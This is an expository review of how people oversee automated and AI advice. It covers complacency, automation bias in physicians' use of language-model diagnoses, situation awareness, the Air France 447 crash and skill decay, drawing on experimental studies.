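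People who seldom check a reliable instrument may be right to do so, since attention given to one instrument is not available for another. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed failure does not prove complacency, because even a person who divides her attention in the best possible way will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. To show that she was complacent, a researcher has to work out how often she should have looked and show that she looked less often than that.

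*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* tries to work out how often people should check the automation in a similar flight simulation by assigning a penalty to each way of dividing attention. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it inefficiently. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less so. In this model, the best rate of checking was the same however reliable the automation was. These conclusions depend heavily on the penalties the researcher chooses.

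A simple calculation shows why the costs matter. Let p be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, d the chance that a check reveals this, L the loss if nobody notices, and c the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

Suppose, for illustration, that a check takes 2 minutes and catches 80 per cent of wrong recommendations, and that an error nobody catches causes an hour of extra work:

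- if 10 per cent of recommendations are wrong, a check saves 0.10 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes on average, so it is worth doing;
- if 2 per cent are wrong, it saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 60 = 0.96 minutes, so it is not.

Someone who stops checking in the second case is being sensible, unless the error could kill a patient. L is then so large that she should check in both cases, and stopping would be complacent.

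The physician would have trouble doing this calculation. She rarely knows p, and even if the error rate is 2 per cent overall, it may be much higher for rare diseases. She also spends the two minutes checking, while the patient suffers the harm from a missed error. A physician with a queue outside her door may therefore check as much as her own interests justify but much less than the patient would want.

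### Following an imperfect aid

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that compared the same work with and without an automated aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned them that the aid could miss events or give faulty instructions, and told them that the map and gauges were always right.

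Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 per cent), compared with 0.18 (3 per cent) for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, even though the correct information was on the screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

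The aid nevertheless improved the total score. On the 88 events that it handled correctly, students with the aid averaged 83.0 correct responses and those without it 71.9. On the remaining 12, the averages were 5.6 with the aid and 11.8 without it. Students with the aid therefore gained about eleven correct responses and lost about six. A manager who looked only at the total would see the improvement but not that people had become much worse at catching the aid's errors.

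The students estimated on average that the aid announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. But those who felt that it relieved them of responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, so people can evidently say that a machine is unreliable without treating it as unreliable.

A follow-up compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found that the pairs made no fewer errors of omission or commission, although the student acting as co-pilot in each pair also had to solve arithmetic problems. Skitka adds that a parallel study found automation bias in two-person crews of pilots. A hospital that requires a second signature on each draft should not assume that the second person will catch what the first one missed.

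In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap because attention is central to both. When a machine works well, a person comes to trust it and gives more attention to other tasks. Since the machine seldom fails, nothing bad happens, which encourages her to give it even less attention. Noticing a failure can reverse this process, but she is now less likely to notice one. They found evidence of both problems in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not remove complacency.

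One explanation is that people can look directly at evidence against a recommendation without paying attention to it. A physician could open a scan, sincerely report that she had checked it, and still have missed the clot. Inattention is a weaker explanation when a physician sees the clot, thinks about it, and decides that the model's recommendation probably reflects something she missed. Alberdi (2009) warns that the word "over-reliance" hides such differences. Employers often respond with training or new procedures, which address only some of the causes.

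### Fewer errors without more control

To see how total error differs from human control, suppose a model makes 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong, and a reviewer never overturns a correct one.

| Wrong recommendations | Share the reviewer catches | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 per cent | 2 |
| 10 | 30 per cent | 7 |
| 2, after the developer improves the model | 30 per cent | 1.4 |

With the improved model, the weaker reviewer leaves fewer errors than the careful reviewer did with the old one. Patients are better off, but the weaker reviewer's control has not improved, since she still misses seven of every ten wrong recommendations. If she stopped reading altogether, she would leave 2 errors, and the hospital's figures would still look far better than before. But if the hospital began to see a kind of patient on whom the model did badly, and the model's errors went back up to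 10, most of them would go uncorrected.

Results from real screening programmes leave the same uncertainty. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which radiologists who read mammograms with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Their reading workload fell by 44 per cent. This is good evidence that the combination works, which is what matters to most patients, but the detection rate does not show how often radiologists overruled the software when it was wrong. Measuring that requires knowing which recommendations were wrong and how people responded to them, so most researchers plant the errors themselves.

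### Physicians and wrong advice

Errors planted in advice had large effects on physicians' judgments before language models came into use. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced fell from about 82 to 46 per cent. Sánchez considers evidence from simulated reading sessions like these suggestive but in need of confirmation, because it does not establish how large or lasting the effect would be in practice.

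Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with a language model in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what such models can do and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the physicians were offered unaltered recommendations, while the other half were offered a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

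Physicians with sound advice scored 84.9 per cent, and those with partly wrong advice scored 73.3 per cent. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first choice of diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases with sound advice and 76.1 per cent with partly wrong advice. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest for physicians, only about 70 per cent of each group consulted ChatGPT.

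The score of 73.3 per cent is an average over three cases with sound advice and three with errors. If these physicians matched the other group's 84.9 per cent on the sound cases, they scored about 2 × 73.3 − 84.9 = 61.7 per cent on the cases with errors. The course had clearly not made them immune to bad advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* has since tested another remedy with 72 physicians.

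But Qazi and colleagues compared wrong advice with correct advice, not with an absence of advice. Their result could mean that the errors made physicians do worse than they would have alone, or only that the physicians lost the benefit of good recommendations. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a separate trial also from Pakistan, physicians with only conventional resources scored 42.6 per cent, while those who could also use a language model scored 71.4 per cent. Comparing the two trials suggests that even advice with errors in half the cases was much better than none, if the cases in both were equally hard. However, physicians were not randomised between the trials, so the groups and the cases may have differed.

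A study with an unassisted condition gives a better idea of how much people copy advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant based on GPT-4o produced suggestions in every consultation, but the physicians could see them in only some. When the main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis agreed with it 55.8 per cent of the time if it was visible and 38.8 per cent if it was hidden.

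The physicians therefore often made the same mistake as the model without its influence, presumably because the same symptoms misled both. Counting every agreement with a wrong suggestion as automation bias would have greatly exaggerated the bias. The 17-point difference is a fairer estimate, though it was not statistically significant. Overall, the assistant raised the share of consultations in which the physician's top three diagnoses included the correct one from 62.3 to 74.6 per cent. The benefit may be smaller in ordinary practice, because the unassisted physicians had no reference works to consult and the researchers' affiliations include the company that makes the assistant.

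There is also some evidence that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced their accuracy significantly below baseline.

Training in the specialty seems to protect people from wrong advice, though how much is unclear. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3 per cent of cases when the estimate was sound and 45.3 per cent when it was wrong. For residents in their last two years, the figures were 90.7 and 89.3 per cent. Dratsch's most experienced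 radiologists had far more practice but still lost much accuracy. This may be because the residents read descriptions in which somebody had already picked out what mattered on the image, so a wrong estimate clashed with the text, whereas Dratsch's radiologists had to find the signs themselves.

Physicians can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that 50 American physicians did about equally well with and without GPT-4, with median scores of 76 and 74 per cent respectively. The model alone scored 92 per cent, so the physicians who had it evidently failed to use much of the help it could have provided. Someone who rejects good and bad advice alike has no more control than someone who accepts both, because neither person's decision depends on whether the advice is right. In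 Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, such decisions fail to track the relevant facts.

### Checking in everyday work

Evidence about ordinary work is weaker than evidence from experiments in which researchers plant errors. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI in their jobs. People reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI's ability to do a task, and more when they had more confidence in their own. They also said their thinking had shifted from gathering information to verifying it, and from solving a problem to fitting the AI's answer into their work.

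The survey relies on people's own accounts of their thinking, and the students in Skitka's experiment show how poorly such accounts can match behaviour. People cannot report errors they failed to notice. Thinking less also does not necessarily make work worse, because people may be saving effort on tasks that the AI handles well. Still, the survey results are consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's account, in which trust leads people to pay less attention.

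A large trial in two Chinese hospitals seems at first to contradict this evidence. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomised 2,069 patients, two-thirds of whom talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The chatbot took a history and wrote the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot on their own and 4.41 minutes for those who had not used it.

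Tao and colleagues checked whether the 111 specialists were simply adopting the chatbot's conclusions by testing whether a classifier could distinguish the notes of patients who had used the chatbot from those of patients who had not, and it did little better than guessing. They also found no significant difference between the two groups in the recorded history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. They called the classifier's result "compelling evidence" against direct adoption of the chatbot's text.

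Other figures from the trial make this less compelling. In a sample of patients who had used the chatbot, the specialist's diagnosis agreed with its report in 66.7 per cent of cases. Across history, diagnosis and tests, the two disagreed in only 2.8 to 5.7 per cent of cases, and in the remainder the specialist had left that part of the notes blank. When the specialist recorded a diagnosis, it therefore matched the chatbot's more than nine times out of ten. Specialists would write the same correct diagnosis whether they copied it or worked it out alone, so the notes cannot distinguish the two. The trial shows that the chatbot did not noticeably change what specialists wrote. But because the researchers planted no errors, it reveals little about whether the specialists, who spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report, would have caught one.

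The specialists had an advantage over physicians who diagnose from written cases because they spoke to the patient after reading the report, and the patient could contradict it.

### Fluent wording, explanations and the cost of checking

People often think language models mislead physicians by writing so well, an effect NEJM Clinician calls a "fluency trap". This is plausible because readers commonly take clear, confident prose as a sign that the writer knows the subject, and a language model can write equally well whether it is right or wrong. But the trial by Qazi and colleagues cannot show whether this explanation is correct, because both groups read recommendations in ChatGPT's style. To test it, an experimenter would have to give physicians the same wrong diagnosis in polished and in clumsy prose and see which they followed more often.

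Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested explanations more directly in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone. The others had help from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. The gains from the first two forms, 5.0 and 2.5 points respectively, could have been due to chance.

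Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct a model's errors. Their results for wrong diagnoses only partly support this, because reasoning was much safer than a list but no better than little or no explanation. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists adopted the diagnosis in 80.0 per cent of cases if it was at the top of a list, 30.6 per cent if it came with little or no explanation, and 30.4 per cent if it came with reasoning.

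Part of the advantage of written-out reasoning may have come from better advice. The model was right in 80 per cent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75 per cent when it gave a single diagnosis. When it gave a list, the first item was right in 65 per cent. The advantage remained after a statistical correction for these differences in accuracy. It disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three forms of advice were right or all were wrong, but this also excluded the cases where the form of the advice could matter most. The model was wrong in only four of the 20 cases when it gave its reasoning, so the figures for wrong advice depend on very few cases.

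The list did surprisingly badly, given that physicians are taught to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Perhaps a ranked list suggests that somebody has already compared the alternatives, so the reader does not compare them again, but the experiment did not test this. Other research on explanations is mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

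The same article reports that people defer to a machine more as its output becomes harder to verify, as the calculation about the effort of checking would predict. This suggests why explanations have such uneven effects. An explanation that directs the physician to a particular shadow on the scan makes the diagnosis quicker to check, while one that adds three paragraphs of plausible argument gives her more to read without speeding up the check.

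None of these language-model trials varied how long it took to check the advice, so we can only infer how much this matters. The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, three times as long as the physician in the emergency department, and they still missed many errors.

How long a check takes depends partly on the kind of error. If a draft quotes a potassium level, a doctor can compare it with the laboratory result in a few seconds. If the draft argues that the symptoms fit one disease better than another, she has to think through both diseases, which is much of the work of making the diagnosis herself. Omissions take the longest to find because nothing in the text points to them. To discover that a summary has left out one of the patient's drugs, she has to read the full record, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

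## How people lose track of the situation

A physician who signs a correct draft from a language model has made no error, but she may have learned little about her patient. If his blood pressure falls an hour later and the model offers nothing useful, she has to decide what to do from what she already knows. Human-factors researchers call this kind of knowledge situation awareness. It consists of perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

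### Freezing the simulation

The American engineer Mica Endsley set out these three levels in 1988. In the patient's case, the first level is noticing that his blood pressure is 90 over 60 and that he started a new drug at noon. The second is realising that the drug is probably lowering his blood pressure, and the third is expecting the six o'clock dose to lower it further. A physician who reaches only the first level can recite the numbers but doesn't know why they matter.

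Endsley's best-known way of measuring awareness, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, requires a simulation. The experimenter stops it at a random moment, blanks the screens and asks questions at all three levels. A pilot might have to give the aircraft's height, say whether another aircraft is too close, and predict where both will be in two minutes. The experimenter compares the answers with the true state of the simulation. This is more reliable than asking people how aware they feel, since they cannot report what they missed.

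The method rewards memory, which is a weakness because a pilot who knows where to find the altitude has little reason to memorise it. The experimenter also has to decide beforehand which facts matter, which is easier in a simulated flight than in an emergency department.

Poor training or system design can cause an operator's low awareness. Charles Billings, a physician who studied aviation safety, uses a distinction made by Richard Pew in Garland and Endsley's conference volume *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995). Ideal awareness would fully match the real situation, attainable awareness is the most a perfect observer could get from the information available, and actual awareness is what a person has at a given moment. If experts regularly fall short of what is attainable, Billings blames their training or the way the information is presented. If the attainable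 falls far short of the ideal, the designers have usually left out something the operator needs, sometimes deliberately, to stop her from interfering.

### Out of the loop

When operators who only watch or approve a machine's work have to take over, they tend to be slower or perform worse than people who have been doing the task themselves. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, point out that such operators can be slow to notice a failure and may not know how to correct it. Endsley and Esin Kiris proposed in 1995 that the problem comes from lost skill and lost awareness, and that awareness can suffer in three ways.

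People may stop checking because of poor vigilance or complacency. In 1987 a Northwest Airlines crew at Detroit tried to take off without setting the flaps and slats, the movable parts of the wing that give extra lift at low speed. The warning system they relied on failed, and the crash killed everyone on board but one.

People may also keep looking but think less about what they see, because watching a decision takes less mental work than making one. A passenger who has crossed a city several times by taxi may be unable to find the way alone, even though he looked at the same streets as the driver.

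Finally, automation can change the feedback that reaches the operator. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose autopilot used the rudder to compensate for a failing engine. The pilot did not know about the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control.

Endsley and Kiris tested their account on a machine that gave advice, which makes theirs the classic experiment closest to the physician's case. Students made navigation decisions for car journeys with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. It worked at one of five levels:

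- the student decided without it;
- it recommended a choice and the student decided;
- it carried out its choice if the student agreed;
- it carried out its choice unless the student vetoed it;
- it decided and acted alone.

The expert system then failed, and the students had to decide unaided. Those who had used automation had perceived the facts about as well as those who had worked manually, but they understood less of what the facts meant. They also took longer to decide after the failure, especially if the system had been fully automatic. Intermediate levels of control reduced the loss.

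Endsley and Kiris concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause. The scores support this conclusion, since students who had stopped looking should have missed the facts as well as their meaning. However, a slow decision is not necessarily a bad one, and slowness matters much less when there is time to spare.

In a later experiment by Kaber and Endsley, thirty students played a game in which boxes of different colours and sizes drifted towards the centre of a screen. The students earned points for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached the centre. The computer gave them one of ten levels of help. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the computer handed the whole task back to them three times without warning, for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the game three times and asked the students questions.

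The students dealt with the most boxes when they planned the work themselves and the computer helped to carry it out. But the students who had been queuing boxes for the computer recovered badly when it stopped. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to the students concentrating on future boxes and ignoring what was happening at the time.

Unlike in the navigation experiment, the students understood the state of the game better when the computer made or shared the choice of strategy, apparently because they had more time to take it in. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), the full account of the work, also reports higher awareness and a lighter workload when the computer did the choosing. At one level of automation, where the student and the computer both proposed strategies and the computer chose between them, students understood the game relatively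 well but still recovered badly. Automating a decision therefore does not always reduce awareness, and people with good awareness may still recover slowly.

### The trade-off and its critics

Experiments like these are small, and their results conflict. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more at a given stage of the task or also took over later stages. The researchers ranked the systems within each experiment by automation and by results, then measured how well the two rankings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if they agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if there is no consistent relationship.

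| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after taking over from it | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people felt it | 12 | −0.24 |

Onnasch and colleagues found that people with more automation did better in routine work and worse after a breakdown. The trade-off was sharpest in six experiments that compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also selected an action. In these experiments, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after people took over. On this evidence, a language model that organises a patient's results should weaken the physician's ability to take over less than one that also chooses the treatment. But the researchers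 selected these six experiments after seeing the data, so the finding is better treated as a hypothesis.

Sceptics object that most of the experiments used only students. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, accept that the trade-off may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but deny that anyone has shown it in complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments used people other than students. Three of those four measured awareness, and it did not fall significantly in any of them as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control-room simulator. It compared four levels of automation for the plant's procedures, and the operators' awareness rose with automation.

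This is a serious objection to any general claim that automation reduces awareness. It is a weaker objection to claims about recovery, because only one of the five experiments that Jamieson and Skraaning list measured how people performed after taking a task back. That experiment, with air traffic controllers, found no significant effect, but the method counts every non-significant difference as no difference, and a small experiment can easily miss a real one.

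In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends the trade-off model, arguing that simpler and more elaborate versions of it can answer some doubts about its use in design. Endsley replied to the critics in 2018 that designers must decide how much a system does, and that this decision affects how well people can oversee it. Her point holds even if the trade-off turns out to be weak among professionals. To measure its strength, researchers would have to test more professionals taking over after a failure.

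### Air France 447

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. Four hours later it crashed into the Atlantic, killing them all. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, the French accident investigation authority, reconstructs the flight from its data and voice recorders.

At about 2:02 UTC, the captain went to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit. The one flying, in the right-hand seat, had 2,936 hours of experience, and the one on the left had 6,547. They were in cloud near the equator with the autopilot on, expecting turbulence. Ice crystals then probably blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed.

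The next danger was a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

| Time | What happened | What the crew could see or hear | What they said or apparently understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnected, then the automatic thrust. The flying pilot raised the nose sharply | An alarm for the autopilot, wrong airspeeds, two brief stall warnings | "I have the controls", and 11 seconds later his colleague's "we've lost the speeds" |
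| 2:10:18 to 2:10:50 | The aircraft climbed steeply and lost speed. The left-hand speed display became correct again | A series of failure messages and an almost continuous altitude alert | The colleague noticed the climb and asked the flying pilot to descend, then began calling the captain |
| 2:10:51 | The flying pilot applied full thrust and kept raising the nose. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet | A stall warning that lasted 54 seconds, and shaking | Neither mentioned a stall |
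| 2:11:42 | The captain returned as the aircraft fell at about 10,000 feet a minute | The stall warning stopped, though the stall continued | The copilots told him that they had lost control and did not understand why |
| About 2:12:17 | The flying pilot lowered the nose | The airspeeds returned and the stall warning started again | Still nobody identified the stall |
| 2:14:28 | The aircraft hit the sea | Warnings that the ground was close | |

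The crew had only some of the information they needed. The instruments showed that the nose was high and the aircraft was climbing, and the colleague read this correctly. The computers had detected conflicting airspeeds, but the crew received no message about this. The display did not include the angle at which the wings met the air, and the marker for the lowest safe speed had disappeared. One message gave a maximum speed but no minimum. The flight director, a pair of bars that guide the pilot's steering, vanished and came back several times and sometimes indicated that he should raise the nose.

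The stall warning was also misleading. By design, the system did not use the angle of the wings when the measured airspeed was below 60 knots, so the warning stopped when the stall was at its worst. When the pilot finally made the correct control input, the speed rose and the warning came back. In Pew's terms, the crew's actual awareness fell short of the attainable level, which was itself much lower than it needed to be.

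It is less certain what the crew understood, because investigators had to infer it from their words and actions. BEA thinks the flying pilot may have feared he was going too fast. He reduced thrust twice and said he had the impression of speed. Pilots learn to associate shaking with excessive speed as well as with a stall, although on this aircraft it occurs only near a stall. BEA concludes that the crew probably never realised they faced a "simple" loss of airspeed readings.

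The copilots' training was a separate problem, although it met the regulations. Both had trained for unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous few months, but without the burst of messages they met over the Atlantic. Neither had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. They had practised approaching a stall at around 10,000 feet, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. At cruising height, the margin before a stall is much smaller and the controls need gentler movements. This was more a case of skills they had never had a chance to acquire than of skills that had faded.

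Other crews had reacted similarly. BEA studied earlier flights that had lost their airspeed readings while cruising and found that the crews had not carried out the emergency manoeuvre. Almost all those who heard a stall warning had thought it irrelevant.

The accident only partly fits the out-of-the-loop problem. The autopilot had been flying and disconnected suddenly, and the pilots had to diagnose the fault while flying the aircraft. But they had been paying attention before then. They had been discussing the weather and the temperature and had just changed course. BEA's evidence points more to confusing displays, the shock of the first seconds and lack of practice than to a long period of passive monitoring.

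### Whether "lost awareness" explains anything

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in 2004 that terms like "loss of situation awareness" relabel a failure without explaining it. An investigator of the Air France 447 crash would be reasoning in a circle if he said that the pilots did not recover from the stall because they had lost situation awareness, and then cited their failure to recover as evidence of that loss. Billings had given a similar warning at the 1995 conference, where he told researchers not to use the concept to explain an error "because of the circularity problem".

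Hindsight makes the circular reasoning harder to notice. An investigator knows which of the many signals in the cockpit mattered and can list the ones the crew missed, but the crew had to choose among them in under a minute.

Endsley defends situation awareness as a concept on the grounds that it can be measured separately from performance. An experimenter can freeze a simulation, score people's awareness, and test whether the score predicts their performance. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens made much the same reply to Dekker and Hollnagel in 2008. The box game is a good example, because awareness and recovery diverged in it, which could not have happened if they were the same thing.

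This answers the objection only for experiments that measure awareness directly. Onnasch and colleagues also counted certain mistakes, such as following wrong advice, as signs of low awareness. If awareness scores include people's mistakes, they cannot also explain those mistakes. Accident investigators rarely have an independent measure of awareness. BEA's account is useful because, when it cites a loss of awareness, it usually also identifies which display was missing and which exercise the pilots had never done.

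### When the situation is a file

A pilot's situation is the aircraft and the air around it, while the situation of someone reading a language model's answer is whatever the answer is about. A physician needs to know her patient, partly through the record. A lawyer needs to know the dispute and the documents in the file, and a developer needs to know what the program does and what else depends on it. All three also need to know something about how the model produced its draft, such as which documents it used and whether a new result has arrived since.

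The three levels also apply when a lawyer reads a model's summary of a contract. She may perceive that the contract contains a deadline for complaints but not understand that her client has already missed it. She will then not anticipate that the other side will use the missed deadline to have the claim dismissed.

She is far better off than the pilots in one respect, because she can stop and read the file. Only 46 seconds passed between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning, whereas a contract will be the same tomorrow. Many professional tasks allow such a pause, so slow decisions after a failure, the main result of the navigation experiment, should matter less in them. The emergency department is in between, because the physician can often delay a decision, but the patient may get worse and others are waiting.

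But a pause helps only if the person knows she needs one. The autopilot sounded an alarm when it disengaged, and the students in the navigation experiment knew that the expert system had failed. A language model that has misread a record gives no such signal, so the physician has to notice that she needs to take over. The classic experiments on recovery hardly address this problem.

Agents make the user's work more like flying, because the situation keeps changing while the person does something else. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the information a user would have to follow is spread over components that can change or disappear. Even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan, may have no available answer. They also cite interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, who describe developers as "cognitively distant" from the code they have to review. These developers struggle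 to find and fix even simple faults.

*Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) addresses these difficulties by extending the argument Bainbridge made forty years earlier. Endsley's first irony is that AI is still not very intelligent, a claim that capable new systems have made harder to defend. The other four concern the people who use AI, and they have held up better. As a system becomes more capable and adaptive, people find it harder to understand and are less able to compensate for its weaknesses. Its limits and biases also become harder to see, and the more naturally it communicates, the harder it is to judge how far to trust it. Each of these effects widens the gap between actual and ideal awareness, because users who cannot tell where a system is weak do not know which parts of the file to read for themselves. Endsley argues for these effects from earlier research and did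 not measure them in users of language models.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the study people most often cite as evidence of a loss of mental engagement. Three groups of 18 people wrote short essays, one with ChatGPT, one with a search engine and one with no tools, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain rises and falls together. After the first session, 15 people in the ChatGPT group had trouble quoting from the essay they had just written, compared with two in each of the other groups.

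In a fourth session, some participants swapped conditions. Those who had used ChatGPT and now wrote unaided showed weaker brain connectivity than people who had practised without tools, and Kosmyna and colleagues suggested that the earlier sessions had left a "cognitive debt". Only 18 people took part in that session, so the groups being compared were very small. The people who had practised without tools were also more used to writing that way, which could explain the difference without any lasting harm from ChatGPT. Other critics, including Miloš Stanković and colleagues, objected to the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reporting.

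The brain recordings are hard to interpret because weaker connectivity may mean that people learned less, or only that they did less work, which is the tool's purpose. The quotation test is more informative because it resembles one of Endsley's freezes. It asked people about material that should have been in their minds and compared their answers with the text. But a person can forget the wording of an essay and still understand its argument. The participants were also writing for an experiment, and none was responsible for a patient or a client.

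Very few studies have directly measured situation awareness in people who work with language models. Most trials with physicians score the diagnosis, which the physician may have taken from the model, and don't measure what she knew about the patient. An experimenter could measure this by interrupting her just after she signs the model's draft, hiding the screen and asking which drugs the patient takes, what explains the low potassium and what is likely to happen overnight. A comparison group of physicians would have to work from the record alone, because otherwise a poor score might be due to a busy shift rather than the draft.

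## How unused skill decays

If an experimenter interrupts the physician and she cannot say what explains her patient's low potassium, she may not have taken in the record, she may have been making little effort because she expected the model to catch anything important, or she may have forgotten the usual causes after years in which the model always supplied them. Only the last of these is skill decay. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) similarly distinguishes reviewers who have not followed the situation, those who defer to the machine, and those whose competence has deteriorated. A less hectic shift might cure inattention, and a warning about the model's errors might restore effort, but someone who has lost a skill needs practice.

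To tell these causes apart, an experimenter could test physicians before the hospital introduces the model and again a year or two later with the model switched off. Both times, the physicians would get new cases of equal difficulty, the full record, enough time and a strong reason to do their best. A comparison group would work without the model throughout, to show how much scores change for other reasons. If the physicians did badly on the wards but as well as before in the test, the cause would be attention or effort. If they did badly in the test too and improved only with practice, they would have lost skill. The first few test cases would be the most informative, because people start to relearn a task as soon as they do it again. Studies of pilots, accountants and endoscopists each meet only some of these requirements.

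### What people forget when they stop practising

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 results from 53 articles. In a typical experiment, people trained to a set standard, took a test, stopped practising completely and later took the test again. The researchers measured the change as

d = (later average − average just after training) ÷ standard deviation

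where the standard deviation describes how widely people's scores vary. Across all the experiments, d averaged about −0.95. If trainees first averaged 80 points with a standard deviation of 10, they would later average 70.5, which would have put them in roughly the bottom sixth of the original group.

People lost almost no skill within a day, but well over one standard deviation after more than a year. The loss did not grow steadily in between. It was larger after one to two weeks than after one to three months, perhaps because the experiments used different tasks. About half the results came from gaps of a week or less, and only three came from gaps of more than a year. Laboratory studies supplied 88 per cent of the data.

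| Kind of task or measure | Average change (d) |
|---|---|
| Physical tasks, which need strength or coordination | −0.75 |
| Cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions | −1.15 |
| Performance measured by speed | −0.32 |
| Performance measured by accuracy | −1.00 |

Diagnosis is a cognitive task that hospitals judge mainly by accuracy, so these results suggest that diagnostic skill would fade relatively fast. But Arthur and colleagues left out experiments in which people rehearsed a task in their heads, and such rehearsal seems to protect cognitive skills more than physical ones. A physician who thinks a case through before she reads the draft gets some of this rehearsal. The researchers also did not focus on perceptual skills, such as spotting a shadow on a scan.

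A much larger review of skills with a physical component, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), drew on 457 reports. It estimates that people who stop practising lose half their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months and in speed after about 13 months. Skills learned in workplace training may decay less. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* found an average change of only −0.38 and no clear linear relationship with the length of the gap.

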